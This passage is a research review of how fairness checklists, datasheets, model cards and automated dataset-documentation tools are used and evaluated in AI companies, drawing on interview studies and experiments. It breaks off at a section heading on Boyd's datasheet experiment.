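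The rise in use is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The studies recruited different people, and companies have meanwhile created specialist responsible-AI jobs, so later interviewees may have been more likely to know the tools. For fairness checklists, the reported shift is based mainly on comparing two studies that Madaio led, in 2020 and 2024. Interviews were by far the most common method in the 161 papers, and only two papers included a controlled experiment.

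### Should researchers stop designing new tools?

Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues want researchers to pause designing documentation tools and study the organisations that are supposed to use them. They argue that responsibility should move from individuals to institutions, which control the records, the experts and the deadlines. They also want practitioners to press collectively for better documentation, because an employee who resists alone can be reassigned or fired.

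Deng and colleagues' findings support the emphasis on institutions. More than 120 of the 161 papers they reviewed report that companies gave responsible AI less priority than other AI work. At some companies, good documentation now counts towards practitioners' performance targets. This has encouraged them to keep documenting, which a better template alone could not have done.

There is less evidence that general-purpose design holds adoption back. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues did not measure adoption, so they could not check whether the 10 tools with stakeholder involvement spread further than the other 41. Datasheets and model cards are both general-purpose, and Deng and colleagues single them out as increasingly common.

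One advantage of general-purpose tools is that people can compare the results. Suppose a clinic is choosing between three collections of skin images, each from a hospital that devised its own form. One form might record skin type on a six-point scale, another the patient's ethnicity, and the third neither. With a common set of questions, the clinic could at least see which hospital had left an answer blank. Makers of specialised tools recognise the trade-off. One team conceded that its datasheet's focus on healthcare limited its use elsewhere, and Google's team wanted a way to adapt Data Cards "without compromising comparability".

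The other advantage of general-purpose tools is their low cost. A free template can reach thousands of teams, including those at start-ups, which according to Deng and colleagues find it even harder than large companies to secure support for responsible-AI work. A remedy that depends on a strong institution would help start-ups least. But general-purpose tools cost little partly because their price excludes the work each team has to do to adapt them.

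The two positions are largely compatible, because one is mostly about who should answer the questions and the other about what to ask. A hospital could use the standard datasheet, add a page on clinical matters, and give a named person the time and access to records needed to complete it. Specialised datasheets for health, energy and art already build on the general one.

A complete pause on new tools therefore seems too broad, especially for machine-readable formats, since three of the five had features for integration. But a 52nd general questionnaire would add little. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues single out two publications for their concrete plans for integration. One connects documentation to the ethics boards that approve university research, and the other connects it to a machine-learning conference's process for accepting datasets. The boards and the conference can reject work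 if the documentation is missing, so neither plan relies on the goodwill of individuals.

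## Interviews on fairness checklists and specific use cases

At the companies that Madaio and colleagues studied for their 2020 paper, fairness relied on the goodwill of individuals. The researchers developed Microsoft's fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, who worked on 37 products, services or consulting engagements. Fifteen of the practitioners were product or program managers, 13 were data scientists or machine-learning engineers, and the rest included designers, software engineers and consultants.

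The researchers began with 14 interviews about how teams dealt with fairness and what they would want from a checklist. They showed the interviewees a surgical checklist but no AI checklist. Meanwhile, two of the researchers and some of their colleagues drafted a fairness checklist from existing ones and earlier research. In a first round of workshops, 19 people attached notes to items they wanted to change, and coloured dots to items their teams would find especially easy or hard. The researchers revised the checklist and held a second round with 21 people, who also commented on storyboards (short picture sequences) of teams using the checklist well or badly, and drew their own. None of them had yet used the checklist on a product, so their comments on it were predictions.

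### What practitioners hoped a checklist would do

Participants said from experience that few teams had any procedure for finding unfairness. One said that an engineer would occasionally notice a possible fairness problem, discuss it with colleagues and find a specific fix. Often this happened only because the right people sat near each other or met in the hallway.

Individual advocates did most of the fairness work, and it was hard on them. One data scientist felt like an "annoying squeaky wheel" because the project had no checkpoint where people were expected to speak up. A software engineer reported being paid to work fast because competitors released something new every week. A designer described a panel where senior staff told junior designers to do the ethical thing and not worry about their careers, which the designer thought was easy advice for senior people to give.

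Some participants hoped a checklist would help them catch harms they might otherwise miss because they did not know what to look for. Others wanted protection, and compared a checklist to the "big red button" in software security, which lets anyone stop a release without becoming known as a troublemaker. A product manager expected it to secure time and money, because teams dropped work outside the official process first when they got busy. Another wanted a vice-president to see each manager's fairness rating every quarter, in green, yellow or red.

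These hopes drew on experience with other checklists. One participant recalled that teams used to release products despite accessibility problems, and now hold the release until they have fixed them. That is encouraging, but accessibility is easier to check than fairness. Anyone can see whether an image has a text description, while reasonable people can disagree about whether a hiring system is fair. Many participants also believed that a fairness checklist would become part of normal work only if leaders made fairness a priority, so it is hard to say how much of the change in accessibility came from the checklist itself.

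Participants expected particular trouble with checklist items on consulting the groups a system might affect and on monitoring fairness after launch. Most thought they lacked the resources or methods for consultation. After launch, teams typically tracked revenue, speed and the number of users, but not fairness, even if they had tested for it beforehand. Madaio and colleagues kept both kinds of item in the checklist to push organisations to change. But some teams will be given instructions they cannot follow, and may get used to skipping them.

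### The objection that checklists reduce fairness to compliance

Most participants liked the idea of a checklist, but several distrusted it. One data scientist expected that "highly procedural processes" would lead to "really procedural understandings of fairness". Another remembered people completing security checklists and believing their software was then secure when it was not.

One worry was that people would game the checklists. The first of these two data scientists said that companies reward product managers for looking as if they have done the right thing. A manager under that pressure could complete a checklist with as little effort as possible while knowing that the system had problems. The other worry was that well-meaning people who learn about fairness mainly from a form might come to believe that a system is fair once the form is complete, and stop looking for harms.

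Even without a checklist, some practitioners treat fairness as settled after a single exercise. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) held interviews and workshops with 23 practitioners from 17 companies for *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness*. A designer who organised fairness workshops told them that a data scientist had objected to a second one, saying the team had already held a workshop and got the answer.

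In their 2026 review, Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", where a company adopts reviews and documents that satisfy regulators but doesn't change its decisions. They cite legal research on anti-discrimination law, which found that vague duties encouraged employers to set up formal safeguards, and that courts treated these as evidence of diligence even where little else had changed. Completed fairness checklists could serve the same purpose.

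The designers reply that their checklist, which has open-ended items and no thresholds, is meant to start conversations. Madaio and colleagues add that no checklist will work unless the organisation's culture supports it.

This reply deals with one form of gaming, because a team can't manipulate a target that doesn't exist, but it does less to prevent superficial answers, which open-ended items may even make easier. A team asked to scrutinize a plan for harms can write "none found" after five minutes, and an outsider would have to repeat the exercise to know whether that was careless. Requiring error rates for each group at least makes the team measure them, and an outsider can check the results.

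The reply is more convincing about well-meaning teams. If a team is willing to have the discussion, someone who works through five types of harm and considers who gains or loses power will probably develop a broader idea of fairness than someone who only compares error rates.

Participants' hopes for a checklist also conflict with their fears. An official checklist that everyone has to complete protects people who raise fairness concerns. But making it official, and tying managers' ratings to it, also gives people a reason to do the minimum, and careful wording cannot remove that incentive. Madaio and colleagues largely accept this when they say that checklists need a supportive culture, but teams without that culture most need a checklist, and theirs is least reliable there.

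Researchers could find out how serious the problem is by comparing completed checklists with what the teams later changed. Madaio and colleagues planned to pilot their checklist with product teams, but their 2024 follow-up again relied on interviews.

### Thirteen practitioners adapt the checklist

For the follow-up, Madaio and colleagues interviewed 13 practitioners from seven organisations for about an hour each. The participants described a recent project, then thought aloud as they edited the checklist to suit their own system. They also sketched how their team had adapted a checklist, or how it might if it had never done so. Researchers call this adaptation contextualizing.

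The interviews are the most direct evidence on whether people can apply a general fairness checklist to the specific system they are working on, but few participants had tried to do so.

| Earlier experience with checklists | Participants | Quotations in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's fairness checklist | 3 | 9 |
| Deon | 1 | 5 |
| Only checklists unrelated to responsible AI | 2 | 5 |
| None | 7 | 10 |

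About half of the quotations come from people who had never used a checklist for AI fairness or ethics. The most quoted participant, a policy and risk adviser, had never used a checklist of any kind. One of the three people who had used Microsoft's checklist is not quoted.

In their review, Deng and colleagues read too much into this study when they treat it as evidence that fairness checklists have entered daily practice. Nine of the 13 participants did their customising in the interview, and the other four had real experience. Those four are enough to show that some teams use such checklists, but not that use has become common.

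### Cutting and adding items

The fullest account of real use came from a manager of data scientists at a consultancy with health projects, the participant who had used the Deon checklist. The manager's team starts with the standard list and adds concerns specific to the field. It goes through the list at the half-day meeting that opens a project, or at a separate meeting. The only addition the manager named was a rule against sharing protected health information, which concerns privacy more than fairness.

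Other participants were less sure what they were allowed to change. A product manager who had used Microsoft's checklist asked whether a team could skip irrelevant stages. The policy adviser would have broken up the six stages and regrouped the items by theme. Participants mostly expected product or program managers to adapt the checklist, with advice from data scientists. Far fewer mentioned outside experts, although one data scientist in health care wanted to include clinicians, nurses and the person who does the billing.

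Adapting an item can make it far more useful. The company in the mole example, for instance, could add the number of test images it needs to the item on data. But it could also delete the item because such images are expensive, and nobody outside the team would know. Madaio and colleagues wonder how far people can adapt a resource before it no longer reflects its designers' values. In 2020, participants had the most difficulty with the items on consulting affected groups and monitoring after launch. These items are obvious candidates for deletion, and both mainly protect people outside the company.

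The order of the stages causes another difficulty. Many teams now build on a large model that another company has trained, so they join the process partway through and may know little about the training data that the earlier items cover. Madaio and colleagues point out that such a team has to decide for itself which items apply and which are somebody else's job. If the team and the supplier each assume that an item is the other's job, neither does the work.

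### Fitting the checklist into existing reviews

The policy adviser suggested adding fairness items to a review that teams already had to pass, such as the privacy review, because people were tired of reviews. A data scientist interviewed by Deng and colleagues for their 2023 study had done this. The data scientist had written checklists to help product teams look for racial bias, but the company repeatedly refused to adopt them. A colleague then suggested using the privacy impact assessment, a ten-question form that every team had to complete before launching a product or feature. They added some fairness questions to the form and no longer had to persuade anyone to answer them.

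People from other teams then got in touch because they wanted to work on fairness too. This is good evidence that the questions reached people and raised interest, though the data scientist did not report any resulting changes to products. The data scientist doubted the arrangement would last and wanted leaders to give fairness its own resources. A privacy review may also be a poor place to settle conflicts between privacy and fairness, such as whether to record people's race.

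Some participants in the 2024 checklist study wanted to put its items into the software their teams use to plan and release products. But many companies have their own private tools, which are hard to extend. A task in these tools also tends to count as finished once somebody closes it, while a team may have to return to a fairness item each time the data or the users change.

### Turning prompts into tasks

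The policy adviser loved the prompt "consider who will gain power", but expected colleagues to ask, "Well, what do I do about that?" Someone has to turn the prompt into specific tasks that a team can assign to an engineer. For a hiring system, these might include finding out whether rejected applicants can appeal and letting recruiters overrule the software. Participants said that many teams lacked the knowledge or the time to work out such tasks.

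Teams then have to prioritize the tasks, and many participants did not know who had the power to do so. The order itself affects fairness. Madaio and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that teams may put the largest user groups or the most profitable markets first. A team could complete many items and still leave small or poor groups until last.

### Who decides that an item is complete

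Nearly all the participants described some uncertainty about who was responsible for the checklist. A cloud solutions architect, who helped client companies build AI systems, called creating the template a "gray zone" and said that a checklist without an owner tends not to develop. The architect also said that executives at client companies worried about fairness, while middle managers wanted the best performance figures and many young data scientists wanted to top a leaderboard. The people who want a checklist may therefore not be the ones who have to complete it.

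Several participants wondered whether someone should approve the answers. The product manager who had used Microsoft's checklist thought it would help if every project filled it in and a trained adviser then pointed out what the team had missed. They also did not know who could make the final decision to launch or stop. The manager who had used Deon feared that people would treat the checklist as "busywork" if a compliance officer made every project complete it. This manager preferred to give data scientists arguments they could take to the people in charge.

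An expert reviewer could challenge an answer like "none found", which would address the main weakness in the designers' reply. But most participants did not think their organisations had enough people with the expertise. The Deon user's approach needs no reviewer, but it does need colleagues who engage in good faith, and this manager admitted not knowing how to get a company to do that. Where expertise is scarce, a sensible compromise might be to review only the systems that could do the most harm, though neither study tested that.

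### A shared vocabulary

Participants valued the discussions they needed to have to adapt a checklist. People on the same project often knew very different amounts about fairness, and lawyers or designers struggled to discuss it with engineers. For example, the manager who had used Deon said that the team discusses early in a project whether its model should use race or gender. If the aim is to measure whether an outcome differs between groups, the data has to include these attributes. When a later item raises the question again, the team can refer to the earlier discussion instead of starting over. The manager called this shorthand one of the most valuable parts of the process.

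A data scientist who had used Microsoft's checklist said that involving the team in customising it made people aware that fairness was important. The cloud architect thought that after a few projects people would remember the concerns without the template. If so, a checklist may help most the first few times a team uses it, and the copies the team fills in later may be weak evidence of how carefully it works.

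This benefit is better supported than most in the study because people described it from experience. It also complicates the case that Madaio and colleagues made against yes/no questions in 2020, because the best example of a useful conversation came from a team that used Deon. This is only one team, but holding a meeting may matter more than how the items are phrased. Teams would still need to reduce the harms they identify.

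### Spotify's checklist for music recommendations

A company can avoid much of this adaptation by writing a checklist for a single use case. In *Translation, Tracks and Data* (2019), Henriette Cramer and colleagues describe a prototype checklist that draws on published frameworks and a set of dashboards for measuring bias, both of which they developed at the music-streaming company Spotify. The tools are meant to help teams understand their decisions about data, models and how to measure outcomes. Madaio and colleagues noted in 2020 that the checklist was one of the few AI ethics checklists that practitioners had helped to design.

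Each product team using a general checklist has to work out what the items mean for its system. At Spotify, researchers did much of that work in advance for the whole company. Dashboards should also help, because teams can look in their own data for answers to questions about bias.

A checklist about recommending songs is of little use to a bank, though, and few companies have researchers who could write their own. Even at Spotify, fairness software from outside researchers needed continued effort before it was useful in practice, the company says in *Lessons Learned from Algorithmic Impact Assessments in Practice* (2022). There is also little evidence of how widely the checklist spread. Cramer and colleagues called it a prototype, and Madaio and colleagues wrote in 2024 that researchers at Spotify had used it, but that does not show that product teams adopted it.

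### Newer fieldwork from 2025 and 2026

More recent interviews suggest that many practitioners still have no formal process. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and de Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 people with experience in 23 countries about how teams turn a concern about fairness into a requirement, a condition the finished software has to meet.

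Some participants were new to the subject. One said it was the first time he had heard of fairness in this context, and another believed a model was fair if its accuracy exceeded 80%. Ten used no formal technique to promote fairness. At least six said their organisations did not document fairness requirements, and one of these said everything happened through internal meetings. Others kept notes in shared files or project-management software.

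Checklists hardly came up in the interviews. Boufaied and colleagues list them among the tools that help teams keep track of fairness requirements, but their only support is one data science manager, who described planning templates and model cards that broke results down by gender, age and region. This manager had the most thorough documentation of anyone in the study, yet said that fairness would lose priority unless somebody had made it an explicit product requirement. The manager's account fits what practitioners told Madaio and colleagues in 2020 about work outside the official process. It also shows that a team can have good documentation and still put its deadlines first.

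Another participant called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake" compared with adding features. A few said they put fairness first and would extend a deadline for it. Boufaied and colleagues write that most participants left fairness out when they weighed it against performance, usability and deadlines, but they identify only ten of the 26 participants to support this.

This is less encouraging than the 2026 review by Deng and colleagues, which found that fairness testing had moved from improvised efforts to established procedures at many companies. Both may be accurate. The recent studies in the review include fairness specialists with their own testing procedures, while Boufaied and colleagues spoke to people with about four and a half years' experience on average, many of them in research jobs. Fairness work seems to have become routine at some companies but not across the rest of the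 field.

*Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026) examines recruitment procedures at two organisations, using a method more elaborate than a checklist. Analysts model a workflow and identify hazards, the points at which it could treat people unfairly, and practitioners then judge how realistic each hazard is. Some plausible hazards turned out to matter little because the organisation already had a safeguard or because they arose only in unusual circumstances. Other apparent hazards reflected legitimate requirements of the job.

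The researchers conclude that people have to identify hazards separately for each workflow, but can reuse remedies. This suggests that a company could divide a general checklist by sharing a library of possible remedies among all its teams and having each team work out its own list of harms. Participants in both organisations said that the analysis drew their attention to neglected issues, especially the use of generative AI in recruitment, and led them to consider other AI tools, though considering other tools does not in itself change how an organisation treats applicants.

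### Who agrees to an interview

People who volunteer to talk about fairness probably care about it more than their colleagues do. For *Navigating Fairness*, Pant, Hoda and colleagues (2024) accepted only people who had already dealt with fairness at work. Only three suitable people came forward until the researchers offered a voucher worth 50 Australian dollars, and then they found another 19. Deng and colleagues (2023) received 42 responses to the invitation for their second round of workshops, but only six people took part. They thought this was partly because the subject was sensitive and partly because it was hard to find a time that suited everyone.

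Such samples cannot show how common a practice is. In the 2024 checklist study, four of the 13 participants (31%) had used an AI fairness or ethics checklist. Even if the sample had been random, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from 13% to 58%. But the researchers recruited through their own contacts and message boards about AI fairness, so the share among all practitioners could well be lower.

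Memory and politeness may also affect the answers. Three of the four researchers in that study had helped design the checklist they were asking about, so a participant who found it useless might not have said so plainly.

Interviews also can't easily show what a checklist changed. The people most willing to use one were often already raising concerns, so they might have found the same harms without it. To tell whether the checklist made a difference, researchers would need to compare similar teams with and without it, or at least watch a team over time, as Madaio and colleagues recommend. Few have done so. Only three of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work.

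## Interviews on dataset documentation and the dispute over automating it

In the summer of 2020, Heger and colleagues interviewed 14 people on four teams at one large technology company about how they documented data. Most were data scientists, machine-learning scientists or software engineers. The researchers then sent everyone the full list of datasheet questions, in a 15-page Word file, to answer for a dataset they had recently worked with. In a second interview, they asked participants what they thought of the datasheet.

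The teams already kept some records, but these were spread across wikis, shared notebooks, emails and slides. Many participants thought the code that produced a dataset was the best description of it. One team had started recording provenance in a text file after someone developed a model with data whose origin nobody had written down. A team member called it "very useful data" but said it was useless without documentation.

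### Whether people may use a dataset, and whether they should

Participants mainly wanted to record whether the company's privacy policies allowed them to use a dataset. They gave much less thought to whether anyone should use it and what might go wrong. They did not connect the datasheet questions with responsible AI until the interviewers prompted them, in some cases more than once. Even a participant who had trained as a team's contact for responsible AI listed other benefits first.

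Resolving one issue doesn't necessarily resolve the other. The company in the mole example could have permission to use all 10,000 of its images and still have too few that show dark skin.

Participants gave their weakest answers to the questions closest to fairness. Five answered some version of "no" when asked whether there were tasks the dataset should not be used for, and others mentioned only restrictions from policies or regulations. One data scientist objected to a question about the data's potential impact on people, arguing that someone could abuse any data and that a creator should simply document the approved uses. Another participant said they "cannot predict the future".

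These objections have some merit, since nobody can list every misuse of a table of business metrics. But many warnings don't require predicting misuse. For example, the creator of the mole dataset can look at its composition and warn that software trained on it may work badly on dark skin.

Participants could often make the connection once prompted, so the questions may be part of the problem. Heger and colleagues recommend that forms explain why an answer matters. For example, if a creator reports that a dataset identifies demographic groups, the form could include a note that an uneven distribution may make a model less accurate for some of them, with a link to ways of testing for that.

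### Streaming data, short answers and unfamiliar readers

Gebru and colleagues designed the datasheet for static datasets, which rarely change. Heger and colleagues recruited people who worked with such datasets, yet 10 of the 14 chose to document a streaming dataset, to which new data arrives continuously. Some questions made little sense for these datasets. One participant did not know how to give the period of collection, because collection had begun when the company was founded and had never stopped. Another gave the number of records as "> 2 billion". Four participants had datasets that combined several others, and it was unclear whether they should document the combined dataset or the ones within it.

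Few people knew a dataset's whole history. Those who trained models often could not say how the data had been collected, and those who collected it had trouble with the questions about cleaning and labelling. Only one participant asked a colleague to confirm an answer. The others tended to leave gaps or write that they were unsure.

Participants also wrote mainly for themselves. They used terms that outsiders would not understand and often answered only the first part of a question. One replied "Yes" when asked whether older versions of the dataset would remain available and ignored the request to describe how. Of the 11 datasheets that Heger and colleagues analysed, only one had consistently detailed answers.

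Heger and colleagues warn that their study does not evaluate datasheets. They gave participants every question at once, without adapting the list or explaining when in a project to answer each one. Nobody's work depended on the result, so participants had little reason to look for missing facts. The sparse answers therefore show what people write when documentation is optional and time is short, as is still common. The finding about approval is better supported because it also matches how participants described their usual practice.

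Teams that don't know what readers need from documentation can interview them before writing it. *Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency* (Piorkowski, Richards and Hind, 2022) follows a healthcare AI organisation that tried this with FactSheets, IBM's format for documenting AI models and services. The team asked the intended readers what they needed, built a template from the answers, filled it in and checked it with readers. A manager on the team said he had never thought of documentation that way before. Data scientists and engineers with no training in such methods were able to follow the steps, and the template met readers' specific needs while still working for different models. The three researchers work at IBM, and they could interview readers about only two of the four models because the other FactSheets were unfinished.

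### Why documentation gets postponed

Participants at Heger and colleagues' company saw little reward for documenting data. "My job is to ship stuff," one said. Chang and Custis (2022), in *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*, found much the same attitude elsewhere. They interviewed 24 practitioners in 11 countries, eight from large technology companies and the rest from consultancies and AI platform vendors. All worked on documentation in some way, so they were probably more committed to it than their colleagues.

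Chang and Custis sort the obstacles into incentives, tools and content. Some engineers preferred technical projects because documentation did not affect their promotion. A start-up founder called documentation a "luxury", and some consultants' clients told them not to prioritise it. A policy manager at a large company said that teams struggled to see why the questions on a model card were relevant to their work. This suggests that the difficulty of connecting documentation to responsible AI was not limited to the company that Heger and colleagues studied.

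Even participants willing to write documentation had trouble collecting the facts. One data scientist had to write new code for each question about the data and copy the result into the document. Others found that the person familiar with a model had left. Nine of the 24 participants had used public templates such as model cards, which they adapted to their needs. Several participants found questions about future effects and misuse particularly hard.

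Some organisations had made documentation harder to avoid by requiring it before a launch review, listing it among a project's deliverables, or assigning it as a task like any other. One engineer said that finishing his assigned tasks was "itself a reward". Such rules counter the incentive to postpone documentation but do less to improve its quality, because a manager can close a task as soon as a document exists.

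### Two of Google's Data Cards

Pushkarna and colleagues describe two cases in which writing a Data Card led to something more than a finished form.

The first dataset, made for research on fairness in computer vision, had 30,000 photographs. Annotators had labelled the perceived gender and age range of people inside 100,000 rectangles, called bounding boxes. The team wrote the card after preparing the dataset, on the advice of internal reviewers. The card showed that nearly 40% of the age labels were "unknown", and the reviewers could not tell whether that was acceptable. In the discussion that followed, the gaps were traced to small images of people, as 30% of the boxes covered less than 1% of the photograph. Google's template had no section for this, so the team added one on bounding boxes, with charts, and worked out further fields for future image datasets.

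The card led a reader to notice something odd and ask about it, which many documents never do. It also shows why a template has to be extensible. But when teams at Google deleted questions from a copied card, later users of that copy could not recover them, and bringing in updates from the original template took a lot of work.

The second team was building a dataset of Wikipedia biographies to test translation software. It had noticed that some models relied on names to infer a person's gender, and that earlier training data contained too few names from outside the United States. Writing the card made the team reconsider its assumptions and how it had selected the biographies. This delayed the project but, according to Pushkarna and colleagues, produced a "more principled and intentional dataset". Experts who discussed the card with the team pointed out that gender was hard to determine from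 the data. The team then agreed to define perceived gender by the gendered words in each text.

This is the clearest account in these studies of documentation changing a dataset. However, Pushkarna and colleagues designed Data Cards, helped write them and chose which cases to present, and they did not test whether any model became fairer. The team also had a designer's help with the card, which most teams do not have.

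### How long documentation takes

Few figures have been published on how long documentation takes, and all are self-reported. *Experiences with Improving the Transparency of AI Models and Services* (Hind, Houde and colleagues, 2019) includes one from an early trial of FactSheets at IBM.

| Document | Time | What the time covered |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet, most participants | 30 minutes to 3 hours | Answering the questions and noting where the team already kept the information |
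| Datasheet, the one with detailed answers | 5 to 6 hours | The same, of which the answers took only 1 or 2 hours |
| FactSheet | Several hours over two days | Recovering how one data scientist had transformed the training data |
| Data Card for the biographies | About 20 hours | Writing the card, without the extra time for rethinking the dataset |

These times ranged from half an hour to 20 hours, mainly because the people were doing different things. The half-hour effort produced a few one-line answers, while the 20 hours went into a document that several experts had discussed. It is unclear whether the 20 hours counts each person's time separately.

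The FactSheet case shows how writing things down late can add work. It took two days to find the notebook with the transformation steps, even though the dataset had only 1,000 rows and 25 columns and the data scientist who had transformed it was still available. Both Google teams also felt that leaving the card until the end made it seem like much more work.

Shortening the form helps, but does not make it easy to complete. Hind and colleagues gave nine developers a sample FactSheet with 39 questions, and later gave six of them a version with ten. The developers appreciated the shorter list but still found the task difficult and time-consuming. They often did not know what a reader would need, and reducing the number of questions could not solve that problem.

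### The case for automation and the case against

Practitioners usually suggest having software do more of the documentation work. Participants in Heger and colleagues' study wanted forms that skipped irrelevant questions, offered menus instead of blank spaces and filled in answers from the systems that already held the data. Engineers in Chang and Custis's study wanted a tool that would capture information throughout a project. Besides saving time, automation could keep documents current. One participant said they would not have much confidence in a datasheet written two years earlier, and nobody can manually update the size of a dataset that grows every minute.

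"Datasheets for Datasets" objects to automation because filling in the answers is supposed to make creators think. Heger and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote that paper, warn against automating away responsibility but accept software for simple tasks, such as extracting basic facts or attaching a privacy approval. Readers of Google's Data Cards also did not want software to write the fields that contained assumptions or reasons.

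Automating documentation would sacrifice little reflection if people who fill it in by hand already reflect little. In Heger and colleagues' study, most participants answered by hand and still missed the connection to responsible AI. Hind and colleagues found that developers tended to declare questions about bias inapplicable, even when further discussion revealed that bias was possible.

But a few participants found the questions useful. One called them "thought provoking" and began thinking about other datasets while answering. Google's biographies team changed its design. Teams like these would have the most to lose from automation, because they have the time and the people to use the questions well. This is a reason to make automation optional for the harder questions and to reserve the time it saves on the easy ones for answering them, though a manager could just as easily take that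 time away.

### How software extracts documentation

Some dataset documentation is already automated. Platforms such as Hugging Face extract column names, data types and similar facts from the data files. This method cannot determine who labelled the data or why it was collected, so newer systems use large language models to search papers and code repositories for that information.

*CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) describes several tools for automating dataset documentation. CardGen searches a paper and its repository for relevant passages and uses a language model to turn them into a prose card. MOLE extracts more than 30 facts about a dataset in a fixed structure. Its best result was 67.42%, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. CroissantMiner, the paper's own system, produces documentation in the machine-readable Croissant format.

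CroissantMiner's simplest version has three steps. A program first converts the paper to plain text and removes the list of references. A language model then reads the whole text and definitions of 30 fields, and fills in the fields. It is instructed to use only what the paper states and to leave a field empty if the paper does not cover it. Finally, a program checks that the output has the right structure. With the best-scoring model, this costs about 13 cents per paper.

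To test such systems, Arda and colleagues assembled reference answers for 102 papers. A language model drafted the answers and 22 volunteers checked them against the papers, with at least three people rating each field. The main test used 88 of these papers. A program scored the ten fields that hold basic facts, such as the dataset's name and licence. A second language model scored the 20 responsible-AI fields, giving 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for a partly correct one and 0 for a wrong one. A system also got 0 if it missed information in the paper or filled a field that should have been empty. Fields that it correctly left empty did not count.

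The best system, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.709 out of 1, and the weakest scored 0.391. Because of how the test scores empty fields, 0.709 does not mean that 71% of a completed form is right. It also can't be compared with MOLE's 67.42%, which came from a test with different fields and papers. Models stronger than those Arda and colleagues tested have since come out, so current systems may do better.

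The average conceals large differences between fields. These are the best system's scores on some of them.

| Field | Papers that cover it, out of 88 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | 88 | 0.98 |
| How the data was collected | 88 | 0.94 |
| Known limitations | 85 | 0.87 |
| Annotators' demographics | 38 | 0.73 |
| Social impact | 61 | 0.70 |
| Known biases | 68 | 0.66 |
| Sensitive personal information | 26 | 0.53 |
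| Licence | 22 | 0.42 |

The systems do well on subjects that every paper discusses. They score lower on several fields that most papers leave out, partly because they tend to fill them in anyway. Some of these extra answers may be true, since a model could have learned a dataset's licence elsewhere, but a reader would wrongly believe that the paper supported them. The figures for the responsible-AI fields may also be slightly too high. Arda and colleagues had people check 200 of the scores, and the scoring model's results differed from theirs on 57. In 45 of those cases, the model's score was more lenient.

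Arda and colleagues also tried four designs that divided the task into several steps, for instance by giving different groups of fields to separate specialised calls to the model. These did worse than a single reading of the whole paper. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, they left 11% to 15% of the documented responsible-AI fields empty, compared with 2.4% for the single reading. A paper's length made no measurable difference to scores, but scores fell as papers documented less, so extraction helps least with the datasets whose creators wrote the least about them.

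### What software can fill in and what it cannot settle

A perfect score on this test would mean that a system had faithfully reported what a paper contained, so it would also miss any bias the paper's authors had overlooked. None of the 30 fields is specifically about consent or unsuitable uses, although a paper's discussion of limitations may mention both.

For the questions that matter most for fairness, software can usually do part of the work.

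| Question | What software can do | What a person still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| How many images show dark skin? | Count them, if someone has labelled skin tone | Whether the labels are right and the number is sufficient |
| Did people consent? | Find the consent form, or a statement that they agreed | Whether they understood it, and whether it covers the planned use |
| What harm is likely? | Suggest harms that similar data has caused | Which of them matter for this product, and how much risk is acceptable |
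| Which uses are unsuitable? | Collect the restrictions that others have written down | Which further uses to rule out |

Language models could probably suggest more potential harms than the participant who could not predict the future, and that would be valuable. But someone at the company still has to decide whether a harm is serious enough to delay a product, and answer for that decision if it turns out badly.

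Arda and colleagues say their best system is not accurate enough to work unattended. They want it to write drafts for the dataset's authors to review, and they recommend explicit approval from the authors for fields on which their volunteers often disagreed. This would save time, but it relies on people to correct a plausible draft, and one of the researchers' own checks suggests that reviewers may leave too many errors in place. The original reference answers were drafted by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and then checked by people. For ten papers, the researchers had people repeat the checking, starting from drafts by GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's score on those papers rose from 0.673 to 0.930, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.824 to 0.634.

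People who checked different drafts of the same facts approved noticeably different answers. Ten papers is a small sample, and some fields have more than one defensible answer. Dataset creators also know their data better than volunteers do, but they may be in more of a hurry than these volunteers, whose only task was to find mistakes.

It would be safer for software to fill in the counts and dates and prompt the dataset's creator for the rest. If 4% of the mole images show dark skin, the software could calculate that the test set has only 40 such images and prompt the creator to say whether that is enough. This would follow Heger and colleagues' advice to make the link between an answer and a possible harm explicit.

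None of these studies measures whether automation reduces reflection. The evaluation of CroissantMiner scores the finished fields, while the interviews and case studies rely on what people remember thinking. A direct test would give some dataset creators a blank datasheet, others a software-written draft, and a third group a form with automated follow-up questions. Researchers would count the problems each group found and the changes it made to its data. If the two groups with software did as well as the group without it, the main objection to automation would be much weaker.

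## Experiments on whether documentation changes what engineers do

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, gave a datasheet to some engineers but not to others and watched both groups work. Her study is still the most direct test of datasheets.

### A jewellery chain and 171 photographs

Boyd used a meetup group, online forums and referrals from participants to recruit 23 people who worked with machine learning. Twelve were employed practitioners and eight were students, and they had 3.5 years' experience on average. She told them she was studying how engineers handle unfamiliar training data and did not mention ethics.

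Each participant read about a chain of jewellery shops that wanted to catch thieves with hidden cameras at eye level. The chain would start with software that detects faces, and hoped later to recognise repeat offenders and eventually to identify suspicious behaviour. Participants also received 171 photographs of faces, which Boyd described as a random sample of a larger dataset. In fact, she had picked them so that 89% showed people who looked white and 71% showed men.

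Boyd randomly chose 11 of the 23 participants to receive a datasheet as well. Everyone had about 25 minutes to decide whether and how to use the data, thinking aloud while she recorded their voice and screen. She then interviewed them, starting with general questions about their plans and ending with a direct question about ethical or legal issues.

| When the participant first mentioned an ethical issue | With a datasheet | Without |
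|---|---|---|
| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to that question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

Ten of the 11 participants opened the datasheet without encouragement, though three remarked on its length and set it aside for a while. The eleventh never opened it and never mentioned an issue, even when asked directly.

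### How much 7 of 11 against 4 of 12 can show

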